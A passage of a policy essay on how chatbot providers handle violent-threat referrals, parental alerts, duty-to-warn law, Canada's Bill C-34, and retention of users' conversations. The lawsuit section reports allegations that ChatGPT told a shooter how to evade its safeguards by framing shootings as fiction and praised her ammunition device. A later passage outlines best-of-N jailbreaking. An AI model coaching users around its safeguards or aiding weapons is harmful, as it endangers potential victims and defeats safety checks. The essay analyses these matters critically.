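Some conversations worry reviewers without justifying a police visit. If the user is a teenager, OpenAI can alert a parent with a linked account instead. These alerts began in September 2025 and at first covered acute distress. In August 2026, the company planned to add alerts for eating disorders within weeks, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

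Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents when it closes a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). In October, the company said ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat with someone who seemed fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause an account after several such chats. It was also working on alerts to tell parents about those pauses.

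An alert to parents might have helped in Tumbler Ridge. Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor, but OpenAI closed her account three months before parental controls existed, so it could not have alerted a parent that way. Under the current rules, a parent with a linked account would get a message. Parents know whether there are guns in the house, and they can talk to their child that evening. But many families will never link their accounts, and a teenager who opens a second account may not link it.

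Telling a parent can also be dangerous. If a 15-year-old writes that she wants to kill the stepfather who beats her, and the parent account linked to hers is his, an alert would warn the person she is afraid of. Before sending an alert, a reviewer should check whether the conversation describes the parent as a target or an abuser, and if so, look for another adult or a child protection service to contact instead.

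OpenAI said in February 2026, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and again in April that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to notify when the user might need support. Because users choose the contact, they have little reason to call the notification a betrayal. The feature makes most sense for people at risk of suicide, whom OpenAI has said it does not report to the police. It will do little to prevent murders, since someone planning one is unlikely to name a contact who might be alerted.

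### The lawsuits and the chat logs

Survivors and witnesses of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, relatives of the victims and the government of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California. They allege negligence and object both to OpenAI not calling the police and to what ChatGPT told the shooter.

The Canadian Press summarises two articles about those conversations that Mother Jones, an American magazine, published in the autumn of 2026. In September, the magazine reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. In November, citing unnamed sources, it reported that the chatbot had called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and later suggested improvements. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI first failed in how ChatGPT answered her, and referring her to the police would have been a chance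 to make up for that.

The first claim also matters for the novelist with questions about poison. A reviewer who learns that a killer used fiction as a cover will trust the next person who says "it's for a story" a little less, even though most people who say this are telling the truth.

OpenAI and Altman tried to keep the chat logs secret, but US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused their request on 3 December 2026. She found that they had not shown compelling reasons to override the public's usual right to see court records, and that a "blanket" request was especially inappropriate when the press had already reported many of the messages.

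OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the continuing police investigation as reasons to seal the logs. But neither the RCMP nor the province had asked the court to do so, and the province opposed it. The plaintiffs had asked for possible sexual content involving a minor to be redacted, but Corley also refused this request because ChatGPT's responses to such prompts were central to the case. She allowed the parties to withhold conversations about making weapons and explosives while they work out a narrow proposal for sealing them, and set 8 December as the release date for the rest.

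A company in OpenAI's position has mixed motives for keeping the logs secret. They contain the private troubles of a dead teenager, and publishing them might encourage imitators, but they may also embarrass the company and help the people suing it. These mixed motives are a good reason to let a judge decide whether to release the logs. If the logs include the first account, their release will also give outsiders a rare chance to read what OpenAI's staff were debating in June 2025 and judge whether it called for a referral.

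### What American law allows

OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that restricts what certain communications companies may disclose about their users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her finding also matters for police referrals, because the Act contains the main federal rule on disclosure in emergencies.

Under that rule, a provider may give the contents of a user's communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to someone requires disclosure without delay. The provider doesn't have to wait for a court order, but it also doesn't have to disclose anything. Federal law requires a company to report suspected child sexual abuse material that it finds, but not a plan for a murder.

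The emergency rule fits the looser criteria badly. A promise to kill someone this month is clearly an emergency, but it is harder to argue that disclosure can't wait when a user is fixated on violence and has given no date. The Act also lets a provider disclose messages with the user's consent. A provider might argue that users consented by accepting its privacy policy, though few of them will have read it with disclosure to the police in mind.

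If the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't need these exceptions, and the Act doesn't protect its users. The limits on referral would then come from the company's own promises and other privacy laws. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to make its case in a dispute over sealing, so another court could still reach a different view.

The Act's definition of a government body covers only federal, state and local authorities in the United States. This may be why OpenAI took the Brazilian case to the FBI and let it contact Brazil. Using the FBI also spares the company from working out which foreign police officer to call and whether to trust them. Trust is a serious concern because in some countries a user could face prison for a conversation about religion or sexuality. A provider that dealt directly with every police force would need to know a great deal about each one.

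### A therapist's duty to warn

Altman compared ChatGPT to a therapist, so therapists' obligations are relevant here. In 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could tell that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff, and asked the campus police to detain the student. Officers questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and the student killed her two months later.

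In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a case brought by the parents of a woman killed by a therapy patient, California's supreme court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later passed a narrower law, under which the duty applies only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Rules vary between states, and some states allow therapists to give a warning without requiring it.

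| | Therapist in California | OpenAI since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious threat against an identifiable person | An imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user names no target |
| Is there a duty? | Yes, under state law | No federal duty; the negligence suits may test whether one exists |
| Who gets the warning | The intended victim and the police | The police |
| Basis for the judgement | Professional training and meetings with the patient | Text and account details, with expert advice in difficult cases |

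OpenAI's criteria are broader than the law for therapists in one respect, because OpenAI can report someone who hasn't indicated a victim. That is odd, since a therapist knows much more about the person. A therapist can ask what a patient meant, hear the tone of the answer, arrange another appointment or try to get them admitted to hospital. OpenAI's reviewers usually have a transcript of someone they have never met. A chatbot could ask follow-up questions, but it would then be gathering evidence from someone who thought it was trying to help.

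The therapist's duty also includes warning the intended victim, which OpenAI's published criteria do not mention. In the Berkeley case, the police knew about the threat but Tarasoff did not. A provider will often be unable to find the victim, and a call from a stranger at a technology company might frighten her without making her safer. But the provider could at least tell the police that the user had named a target and ask them to warn her.

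Duties to warn may have the discouraging effect that OpenAI's critics feared. In a 2014 paper, the economist Griffin Edwards used differences in when US states adopted such laws and found that mandatory ones increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped telling therapists about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. This is one study, and a rise of that size is hard to separate from other influences on homicide rates. Chatbot users might react less than patients do because many of them don't know that anyone can read their conversations, though this difference would shrink as more people found out.

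The Tarasoff ruling came from a negligence suit, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are also suing for negligence in California. Courts could create a duty for chatbot companies in much the same way. OpenAI will presumably argue that it doesn't have the kind of special relationship with its hundreds of millions of users that a therapist has with a patient.

### Canada's bill

Canada's federal government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June 2026. The bill would require operators of regulated chatbots to "act responsibly", which includes having measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations. It covers publicly accessible chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapeutic support, and would probably apply to ChatGPT.

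The crisis measures in Canada's federal AI bill apply to self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Intervention could mean showing a helpline number, alerting a relative or calling the police. The government could add detail through regulations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details.

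Canada's Bill C-34 would require operators to publish safety plans with their policies and internal statistics. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* contrasts this requirement with a duty to report particular incidents. Canadians who wanted a plain legal duty to report threats may therefore be disappointed. GALA's *new digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that a new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police. British Columbia's attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

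Guidance has an advantage over a fixed duty because the Commission could revise it as evidence about referrals came in. But a company facing large fines may not see guidance as optional. GALA puts the maximum fine at C$20 million or 5% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in the Epoch Times, gives the revenue figure as 3%. It argues that vague obligations and heavy penalties will push companies to do more than the law requires. That seems likely at either figure, especially if companies can be fined for failing to report but not for mistaken reports.

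The bill also includes a section headed "Proactive search of content not required". If that applies to chatbots, a company could comply while looking for very little, and so find few crises in which to intervene. Requiring a search would raise constitutional problems. On 19 October, the government tabled a statement on the rights the bill affects, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search by the state among them. A company that chooses to scan conversations isn't the state, but a court might see it differently if Parliament had ordered the company to scan and report.

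### Google and Anthropic

Providers' thresholds are hard to compare because their published rules cover different situations. Google's general policy on government requests applies when an agency contacts it about an emergency. Google may give the agency information if it reasonably believes that this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and its examples include bomb threats, school shootings and suicide prevention. OpenAI's criteria govern when the company contacts the police without being asked. Its August 2025 rule was narrower than Google's policy because it left out self-harm.

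A user can't tell from these documents whether Google or Anthropic would have reported the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025. Anthropic's promise to report child sexual abuse material doesn't help with the comparison, because the file or the request is often itself the offence, while the difficulty with threats of violence is predicting what the user will do next.

### What a lower threshold buys

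The choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that a user really will try to kill someone, *s* the chance that a referral stops the attempt, *L* the harm of a killing and *C* the harm that a mistaken referral does to an innocent user. Referring the user does more good than harm if

*p* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *sL*)

Suppose a referral has a one in four chance of preventing the killing. If the police make a polite visit, a mistaken referral might do a thousandth as much harm as a killing, and the provider should refer anyone with more than about a 0.4% chance of attempting one. If the police break down the door and hold the person for weeks, a mistaken referral might do a fiftieth as much harm as a killing, and the threshold rises to about 7%. If the police mostly file reports and forget them, so that a referral prevents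 only one killing in 50, the threshold is about 5% even if a mistaken referral does no more harm than a polite visit.

The next table applies this to a hypothetical quarter. The middle row uses OpenAI's count of 200 referrals, and every other figure is invented.

| Whom the provider refers | Referrals | Real plans | Mistaken referrals | Extra mistakes for each extra plan found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
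| Users who reveal a target, means and timing | 50 | 15 | 35 | about 2 |
| Also users who make serious threats but leave out a detail | 200 | 24 | 176 | about 16 |
| Also users who are fixated on violence but reveal no plan | 2,200 | 34 | 2,166 | 199 |

A provider considering a lower threshold should look at the cases it would add and ignore its overall accuracy, which can be misleading. In the middle row, 12% of all referrals are right, but only nine of the 150 cases that the looser rule added were real, or 6%. Of the 2,000 cases added in the last row, 0.5% were real.

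By the earlier calculation, even the 2,000 fixated users are just worth referring if each mistake means only a polite visit, but the provider shouldn't refer even the 150 with a missing detail if each mistake means a raid and weeks in a cell. The right threshold depends heavily on what the police do, which the provider doesn't control and may not be able to predict. The provider can influence the response by saying plainly how uncertain it is, sending the whole exchange, and mentioning any sign that the person is suicidal or unwell. In weaker cases, it could first contact an unarmed local crisis team, where one takes such calls.

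The inequality leaves out people who stop asking for help because they have heard about referrals. Their loss grows with publicity as well as with the number of referrals, and reviewers never see these people. The inequality also leaves out people who intend violence and learn to call it fiction or move to a model that runs on their own computer. Both omissions are reasons to set the threshold higher than the calculation suggests.

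Legal pressure favors reporting. If a provider stays silent and someone dies, the family can sue and newspapers will cover it, but a harmless user who is visited by the police because of a provider's report may never learn who made it or be able to prove any loss. After Tumbler Ridge, a cautious company lawyer will probably advise reporting more. Users who are wrongly reported need some protection, such as a notice from the provider once the police have closed the case and a way to have the record corrected.

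### The figures nobody has published

OpenAI hasn't said how many of its referrals proved justified. Rijo lists other gaps in the October announcement, including which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many involved threats against particular people, and how many led to arrests or charges. The company has promised a safety report every six months, and the first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It has committed to "meaningful findings" but hasn't said which figures it will include.

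Data on arrests and charges would be useful but would be a poor measure of whether a referral was right. Brazilian police arrested a man who may have been dangerous even though prosecutors had not charged him by mid-September. Some good referrals will lead to no arrest because a visit or hospital admission was enough. OpenAI could ask each agency to choose from a short list of outcomes: evidence of a plan, a person in crisis who needed help, nothing of concern, a hoax or mistaken identity, or no follow-up. Many agencies won't reply, and the number that don't would also be worth publishing, because a referral can protect people only if someone acts on it.

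The cases a provider decides not to refer to the police matter as much as the ones it refers. OpenAI could report how many accounts it banned for violence and how many of those it considered referring. It could also have independent experts reread a random sample of the cases it did not refer, without telling them what the company had decided. If the experts would have called the police in many of those cases, the threshold is too high or OpenAI's reviewers are misapplying it. The sample would need to be large, because perhaps only one in thousands of banned users will go on to kill someone.

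## Deciding how long to keep conversations

Keeping conversations longer gives reviewers more material to examine, but a thief, a court or a curious employee can also gain access to whatever the provider still has.

### What storage is for

Some misuse develops slowly. The Brazilian farmer exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months before his arrest, and reviewers who could see only the last 30 days would have missed the first few weeks.

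Other misuse is repetitive. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which explains why some business customers can no longer avoid storage altogether, gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking". An attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. The attack is obvious when 300 versions arrive in a row, even though each may look like a clumsy question. Anthropic adds that espionage and extortion campaigns may be detectable only when its classifiers can analyze many requests together.

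For those customers, Anthropic deletes unflagged text after 30 days, even though the rule covers its most capable models. The company evidently thinks a month is enough to spot most of these patterns, so anyone who wants to keep text longer needs a reason other than spotting them.

The best reason to keep conversations is that they are evidence. Anthropic could not judge appeals against its bans fairly without the conversations that led to them. A wrongly banned user may otherwise have no way to dispute a classifier's score. The records are also useful if the police ask questions a year later. Recognising banned users who come back is a weaker reason, because that mostly takes account details rather than old messages.

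The longer a provider keeps conversations, the more of them a single break-in or court order could expose. Suppose someone has 1,000 conversations a year and deletes each one as soon as it ends. A provider that erases deleted conversations after 30 days will hold about 82 of them at any time, while one that keeps them for five years will eventually hold 5,000.

Providers can also reduce the risk by collecting less. In one test, SpaceXAI's coding tool, Grok Build, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, promised that everything users had uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted", but customers cannot easily check that.

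### Current periods

The table covers consumer accounts. It draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Europe privacy policy* (2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's Gemini privacy notice, and a 2025 FAQ for Grok users from xAI (now SpaceXAI). The Grok FAQ is old, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, quotes the same 30-day rule for deleted chats from xAI's privacy policy.

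| Conversation or record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in the user's history | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted by the user | Erased within 30 days | Erased within 30 days | Erased, unless a reviewer has read it | Erased within 30 days |
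| Temporary, incognito or private | Up to 30 days | No period given | 72 hours | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged or reviewed | May be kept after a ban; no period given | Up to 2 years if flagged | Up to 3 years if a reviewer has read it | May be kept for safety; no period given |
| Derived records | No period given | Classifier scores for flagged chats, up to 7 years | Some usage data, until the user deletes the Google account | No period given |

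All four companies allow themselves to keep some data longer for legal or security reasons. Anthropic tells its business customers that it deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless it has flagged them.

The 30-day figures, which attract the most attention, only help people who delete their conversations. Google's automatic deletion does more for people who never delete theirs. Microsoft's older Copilot app also stores conversations for 18 months by default. For the version released in August 2026, Microsoft explains how to delete chats but gives no default period.

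Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, which suggests that keeping chats for 30 days is a choice rather than a technical necessity. The shorter period gives Google less time to notice a pattern of misuse that develops slowly. Once a reviewer has read a chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account but keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. This applies to chats reviewed to improve Gemini's answers as well as those reviewed for safety, so a user may be unable to erase a conversation that someone read only to judge the quality of an answer.

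Anthropic deserves credit for being the only one of the four to give separate periods for flagged text and for the scores derived from it. But the periods are hard to defend. They start with an automated flag, whether or not a person has agreed with it. After two years the text may be gone, and for up to five more years the score can remain with no way to check whether it was right. At the false-flag rate assumed earlier, someone with 1,000 conversations a year would have about two harmless conversations and seven mistaken scores on file at any time.

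### Anthropic's change in 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic used consumers' conversations for training only if they turned that setting on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, compared the old and new privacy policies and found that Anthropic would use the conversations unless people turned the setting off. This fits Christakis's description of the setting.

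Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, the company would keep users' data for up to five years if they allowed training on it. Everyone else stayed on the existing 30-day period, which for a saved chat starts when the user deletes it. The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions, and covered only new conversations and old ones that the user resumed. Existing users had until 8 October to choose whether to allow training, and had to choose to keep using Claude.

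Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from a training run already in progress or from a model trained on it.

Anthropic gave both safety and commercial reasons for the new rule. It said the data would strengthen its safeguards against scams and abuse, and would make its detection systems "more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations". The data could plausibly do that, but Anthropic was already keeping the conversations its classifiers had flagged, including harmless ones flagged by mistake. A 2024 version of its help page, *How long do you store personal data?*, listed retention periods of two years for flagged text and seven years for classifier scores. The new rule mainly added conversations that no classifier had flagged. These may help Anthropic find misuse it had missed, but they are probably most useful for making Claude better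 at coding, analysis and other ordinary work, which Anthropic also mentioned.

The new period is shorter for feedback, which is now kept for five years. The 2024 page gave ten years for data that people had actively agreed to share, such as feedback and bug reports. But a ten-year rule for people who volunteer data affects far fewer conversations than a five-year rule for everyone who doesn't change a setting.

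Critics focused on the training toggle. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a pop-up with a large black "Accept" button and a small toggle for training that was already on. A "dark pattern" is a design that steers people into a choice they might not otherwise make. The Decoder argued that the pop-up broke European data protection law, under which a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

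That argument works only if Anthropic needed consent. European law also lets a company process data without consent if its "legitimate interests" outweigh the effect on users, and Google relies on this ground for much of its model improvement. A regulator might accept this ground for training and still object to the pop-up, because people are entitled to a fair chance to refuse.

Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* called the change "quiet", which seems unfair because every existing user had to choose whether to accept it. The problem was that accepting was the easiest choice. Anthropic could have shown two buttons of equal size, and its safety argument would have been more convincing if the company had trusted users to agree with it.

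### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including conversations that users had deleted, overriding the company's promise to delete them. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used it to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

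Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, listed who was affected. Lightcap was then OpenAI's chief operating officer.

| Covered by the order | Not covered |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| Ordinary API customers | API customers with zero data retention |

OpenAI stored the data separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team open it, and only to meet legal obligations. The company called the order an overreach and appealed. Its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but in October it still held some conversations from April to September because the publishers continued to demand them. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

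A short retention period did not protect users here, because the order applied to data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. Only a provider that never stores conversations can be sure it will have nothing to preserve, but it would also be unable to investigate misuse or hear appeals.

OpenAI later had to hand over conversations from a different collection. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the publishers asked for 120 million logs in July 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. In October, OpenAI proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026.

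The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats. The publishers' lawyers therefore received conversations that ordinary users had kept in their history.

Stein accepted that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users well enough. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein found the privacy interests there far greater, since ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. They did so to get an answer, though, and under contextual integrity, sharing those words with a newspaper's lawyers needs its own justification. The justification here was fairly good, because the publishers had a serious claim and no other way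 to test it, and the sample was at most about a thousandth of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held.

The publishers went on to ask OpenAI to retrieve what could be millions of deleted chats, Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases, also called for a protocol to de-identify these logs.

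In July, the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and asked for sanctions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The News Plaintiffs (2026) also argued in their motion that OpenAI already had searchable, de-identified collections of logs when it persuaded them to accept the smaller sample. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, says one of these collections held about 78 million conversations. He also reports the allegation that OpenAI deleted billions of outputs after the publishers sued, and that it removed so much from the 20 million logs that the court called them unusable. These are the publishers' claims. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright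 question at the start of November.

If the claim about the 78 million is right, it matters to users as well as publishers. OpenAI told users that it was resisting the demands in order to protect their privacy. Its argument that searching old conversations would intrude on users is harder to believe if it had already built a collection of them to search for its own purposes.

### One deleted conversation

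Suppose the novelist asks a chatbot about heart tablets on 1 March 2026 and deletes the conversation that evening. It disappears from her screen immediately.

If nothing flagged the conversation, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI should erase it by 31 March. A copy may survive if the user had allowed training on her conversations. OpenAI's promise to erase conversations does not cover those it has already de-identified and separated from her account, and a company cannot easily remove what a finished model has learned.

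If Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, the company may keep the text until March 2028 and the score until March 2033, even though she deleted the conversation. These dates assume that both periods run from the flag. OpenAI says it may keep content it has banned, or the content of a banned account, and gives no end date. If an OpenAI reviewer dismissed the flag, the 30-day rule may still apply, although the company's general security exception is broad enough to cover cases without a ban.

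If a court has ordered the provider to keep a conversation, nobody can tell the user when it will be erased. If a user deleted a ChatGPT conversation on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would normally have erased it by 1 July, but the court order in the New York Times case required OpenAI to keep it. Unless the user was in one of the exempt European countries, OpenAI may still have been holding it that October.

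The provider can't do much about a court order, but it can let a reviewer's decision determine how long it keeps a flagged conversation. In the earlier hypothetical, a two-year rule that starts with the flag would make the company store 1,000 harmless conversations to keep nine real plans. If a second check or a reviewer dismissed most of the false alarms within a month, and the normal 30-day rule then applied, the company would keep very few harmless conversations for two years.

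The drawback is that a poisoner whom a reviewer cleared in March would look like a new user in June. The provider could keep a one-line note for a year, with the date, the type of concern and the reviewer's decision to dismiss it. The note would reveal far less than the conversation. If the provider bans a user, it could keep the text until the appeal deadline has passed, and longer only if there is an appeal, a police referral or a lawsuit. It should delete any score along with the text.

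### Privilege for AI conversations

In June 2025, Altman responded to the preservation order by comparing chatbots with lawyers and doctors and calling for "AI privilege". A legal privilege lets people keep certain conversations out of court, so that they can speak openly to someone whose help they need.

The privilege Altman wanted would restrict courts and governments, but OpenAI would still scan conversations as before. In a post on teenage safety that September, he said the company was pressing policymakers for stronger protection, but that automated systems would still monitor for serious misuse and people might review threats to someone's life. The privilege would not shorten any retention period or protect users if someone stole the data.

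A privilege for AI conversations would also suit OpenAI, which is fighting several lawsuits in which users' conversations are the main evidence. Such a privilege might have kept the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages from the families of the people she killed, depending on its exceptions. Attorney-client privilege has an exception for clients who seek help with a future crime, and an AI version would need at least the same exception. It should also belong to the user, so that a provider could not invoke it to protect itself.

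There is still a case for giving chatbot conversations the kind of legal protection that consultations with a doctor get. People ask chatbots the questions they would ask a doctor if they could afford one, and it seems arbitrary to protect only those who can pay. But a chatbot, unlike a doctor, has no licence to lose, and most chatbot conversations are nothing like a consultation. A narrower rule could cover health and legal advice and leave other requests, such as those for recipes, under the ordinary rules of evidence.

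Two American court decisions in February 2026 did not create such a privilege. In *United States v. Heppner*, a financier charged with fraud had used Claude to work on his defence and then sent the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, the lawyers had not told Heppner to use it, and he could not reasonably expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities.

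In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a woman representing herself in an employment case to hand over her ChatGPT material. The judge relied on a separate rule that protects work prepared for a lawsuit. The woman kept that protection because sharing such work with a tool does not give it to the other side. The rule helps people in litigation, but it would not protect a novelist's conversations or those of someone who had asked about a rash.

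*Heppner* gives providers a reason to be careful about the rights they reserve. If a clause lets a company disclose conversations whenever it sees fit, a court can later use that clause as evidence that the user's conversations were not private.

### What people think "delete" means

In *"If I press delete, it's gone"* (2018), the Google researchers Ambar Murillo, Andreas Kramm, Sebastian Schnorf and Alexander De Luca interviewed 22 people about deleting things online. Some participants thought only about the interface and believed that anything gone from the screen no longer existed. Others knew that a company's servers might still hold it, and could explain this in varying detail. Participants disliked general expiry periods and preferred ones they could control.

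The study is small and predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how many chatbot users hold each view. But chatbot companies make it easy for users to repeat a mistake the study describes. A private conversation may stay on a server for days or weeks, and a reviewer may read it, but names such as "temporary" and "incognito", and the ghost icon that starts a private chat in Grok, suggest that it disappears when the window closes.

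Users' preference for control supports letting them choose an auto-delete period, as Google does, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer the same choice for ordinary chats. Providers can't offer it for flagged conversations, because someone planning a poisoning could use it to delete the evidence. But they can correct the misunderstanding about deletion when a user presses "delete". In the confirmation message, the provider could give the date by which it will erase the conversation and add that it keeps some conversations longer for safety or legal reasons. Showing everyone the same message would avoid tipping off users whose conversations have been flagged.

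## Exempting business customers

AI companies reserve their strictest privacy terms for businesses. An approved customer can use a provider's models without the provider storing its prompts afterwards or letting staff read them. No consumer plan offers this, however expensive. OpenAI excludes its Free, Go, Plus and Pro users, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, according to its *API and data retention*.

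### What the exemptions switch off

By default, OpenAI keeps what business customers send through its API for up to 30 days in "abuse monitoring logs", which can also contain classifier results. A customer that wants its text left out must apply through the sales team and accept extra requirements. It can then choose between two arrangements. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves the text out of the logs but still lets the customer use features that store conversations. Zero data retention also turns off storage in the main services.

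Anthropic also takes requests for zero data retention through its sales team and enables it for one organisation at a time. The arrangement covers the API and some uses of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It doesn't cover the ordinary chat windows of Claude Teams and Claude Enterprise, where most office workers would use Claude.

Zero data retention doesn't turn off screening, because software can check a message while the model is answering it. After a flag, Anthropic may keep the prompt and answer for up to two years, while OpenAI receives only a signal about the type of activity and does not let staff see the text, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. A law firm whose harmless question about a murder trial is flagged is therefore better protected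 at OpenAI.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and OpenAI doesn't receive customers' data. When Microsoft detects possible abuse, it may have an AI model review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. If necessary, employees then review the sample, but they need a manager's approval to open it. Customers with a Microsoft account team can apply to turn off human review and the storage of their prompts and answers. Automated review continues, and if it finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account or ask the customer to turn human review back on. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

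| Provider | What an approved customer switches off | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Storage of text after the reply, and reading by staff | Automated checks on each exchange; manual review of suspected child abuse images |
| Anthropic | Storage of text after the reply, unless software flags it | Automated checks, with the results kept; storage of flagged text for up to two years |
| Microsoft Azure | Storage for abuse monitoring, and human review | Automated checks as messages pass through |

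Amazon and Google also sell access to other companies' models through their clouds. In its 2025 documentation, Amazon said that its Bedrock service didn't store prompts or answers and that its abuse detection was fully automated, so customers didn't need to apply for an exemption from human review. Google Cloud could keep suspicious prompts for up to 30 days for its staff to assess. It exempted customers who paid by invoice and let others request an exception.

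*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyer's guide from the consultancy Convective, describes "zero data retention" as one name for several separate promises. A customer can also break the arrangement by accident, because some of Anthropic's features, including uploaded files and batches of requests that run later, have to store data to work. If a programmer at a hospital with zero data retention uses one of these features, nothing blocks the request, and Anthropic stores the data under that feature's own rules.

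### The same prompt from three accounts

Suppose someone asks how many of an uncle's heart tablets would kill him and whether a post-mortem would show it. The table compares this request on a free account, a standard business account that uses the API, and a business account with zero data retention. It assumes the model is not subject to the special rules described below.

| Account | If software flags the prompt | If nothing flags it |
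|---|---|---|
| Free | Reviewers may read it along with the surrounding conversation | It stays in the user's history until the user deletes it |
| Standard business | Reviewers may read it, and the provider may keep it beyond 30 days | The provider deletes it within 30 days |
| Zero data retention | OpenAI gets a signal without the text; Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years | The text is gone after the reply, though Anthropic keeps the classifier's result |

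The provider may also know less about the person when the account belongs to a business. With a free account, it has at least an email address and a general location. If the business makes a writing app for novelists, the provider knows the company, but the person asking about the uncle could be any of the app's users. The provider would have to ask the company for a name before it could make a useful police referral.

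The company also has context that the provider lacks. For example, it can see that a flagged question came from a manuscript the user has been writing for months, and it could quickly clear the user if the provider told it about the flag.

Zero data retention makes the most difference when the first message looks harmless. If a user asks about the side effects of heart tablets on Monday and about post-mortems on Thursday, the provider has no record of Monday's question and has to judge Thursday's alone.

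### Why businesses get exemptions

Professional secrecy is the best argument for exempting a customer. A client's confession is the client's secret, so a lawyer who pastes it into a chatbot can't agree on the client's behalf to let a technology company read it. Microsoft acknowledges that some customers "don't have the right to permit" it to store and review their prompts.

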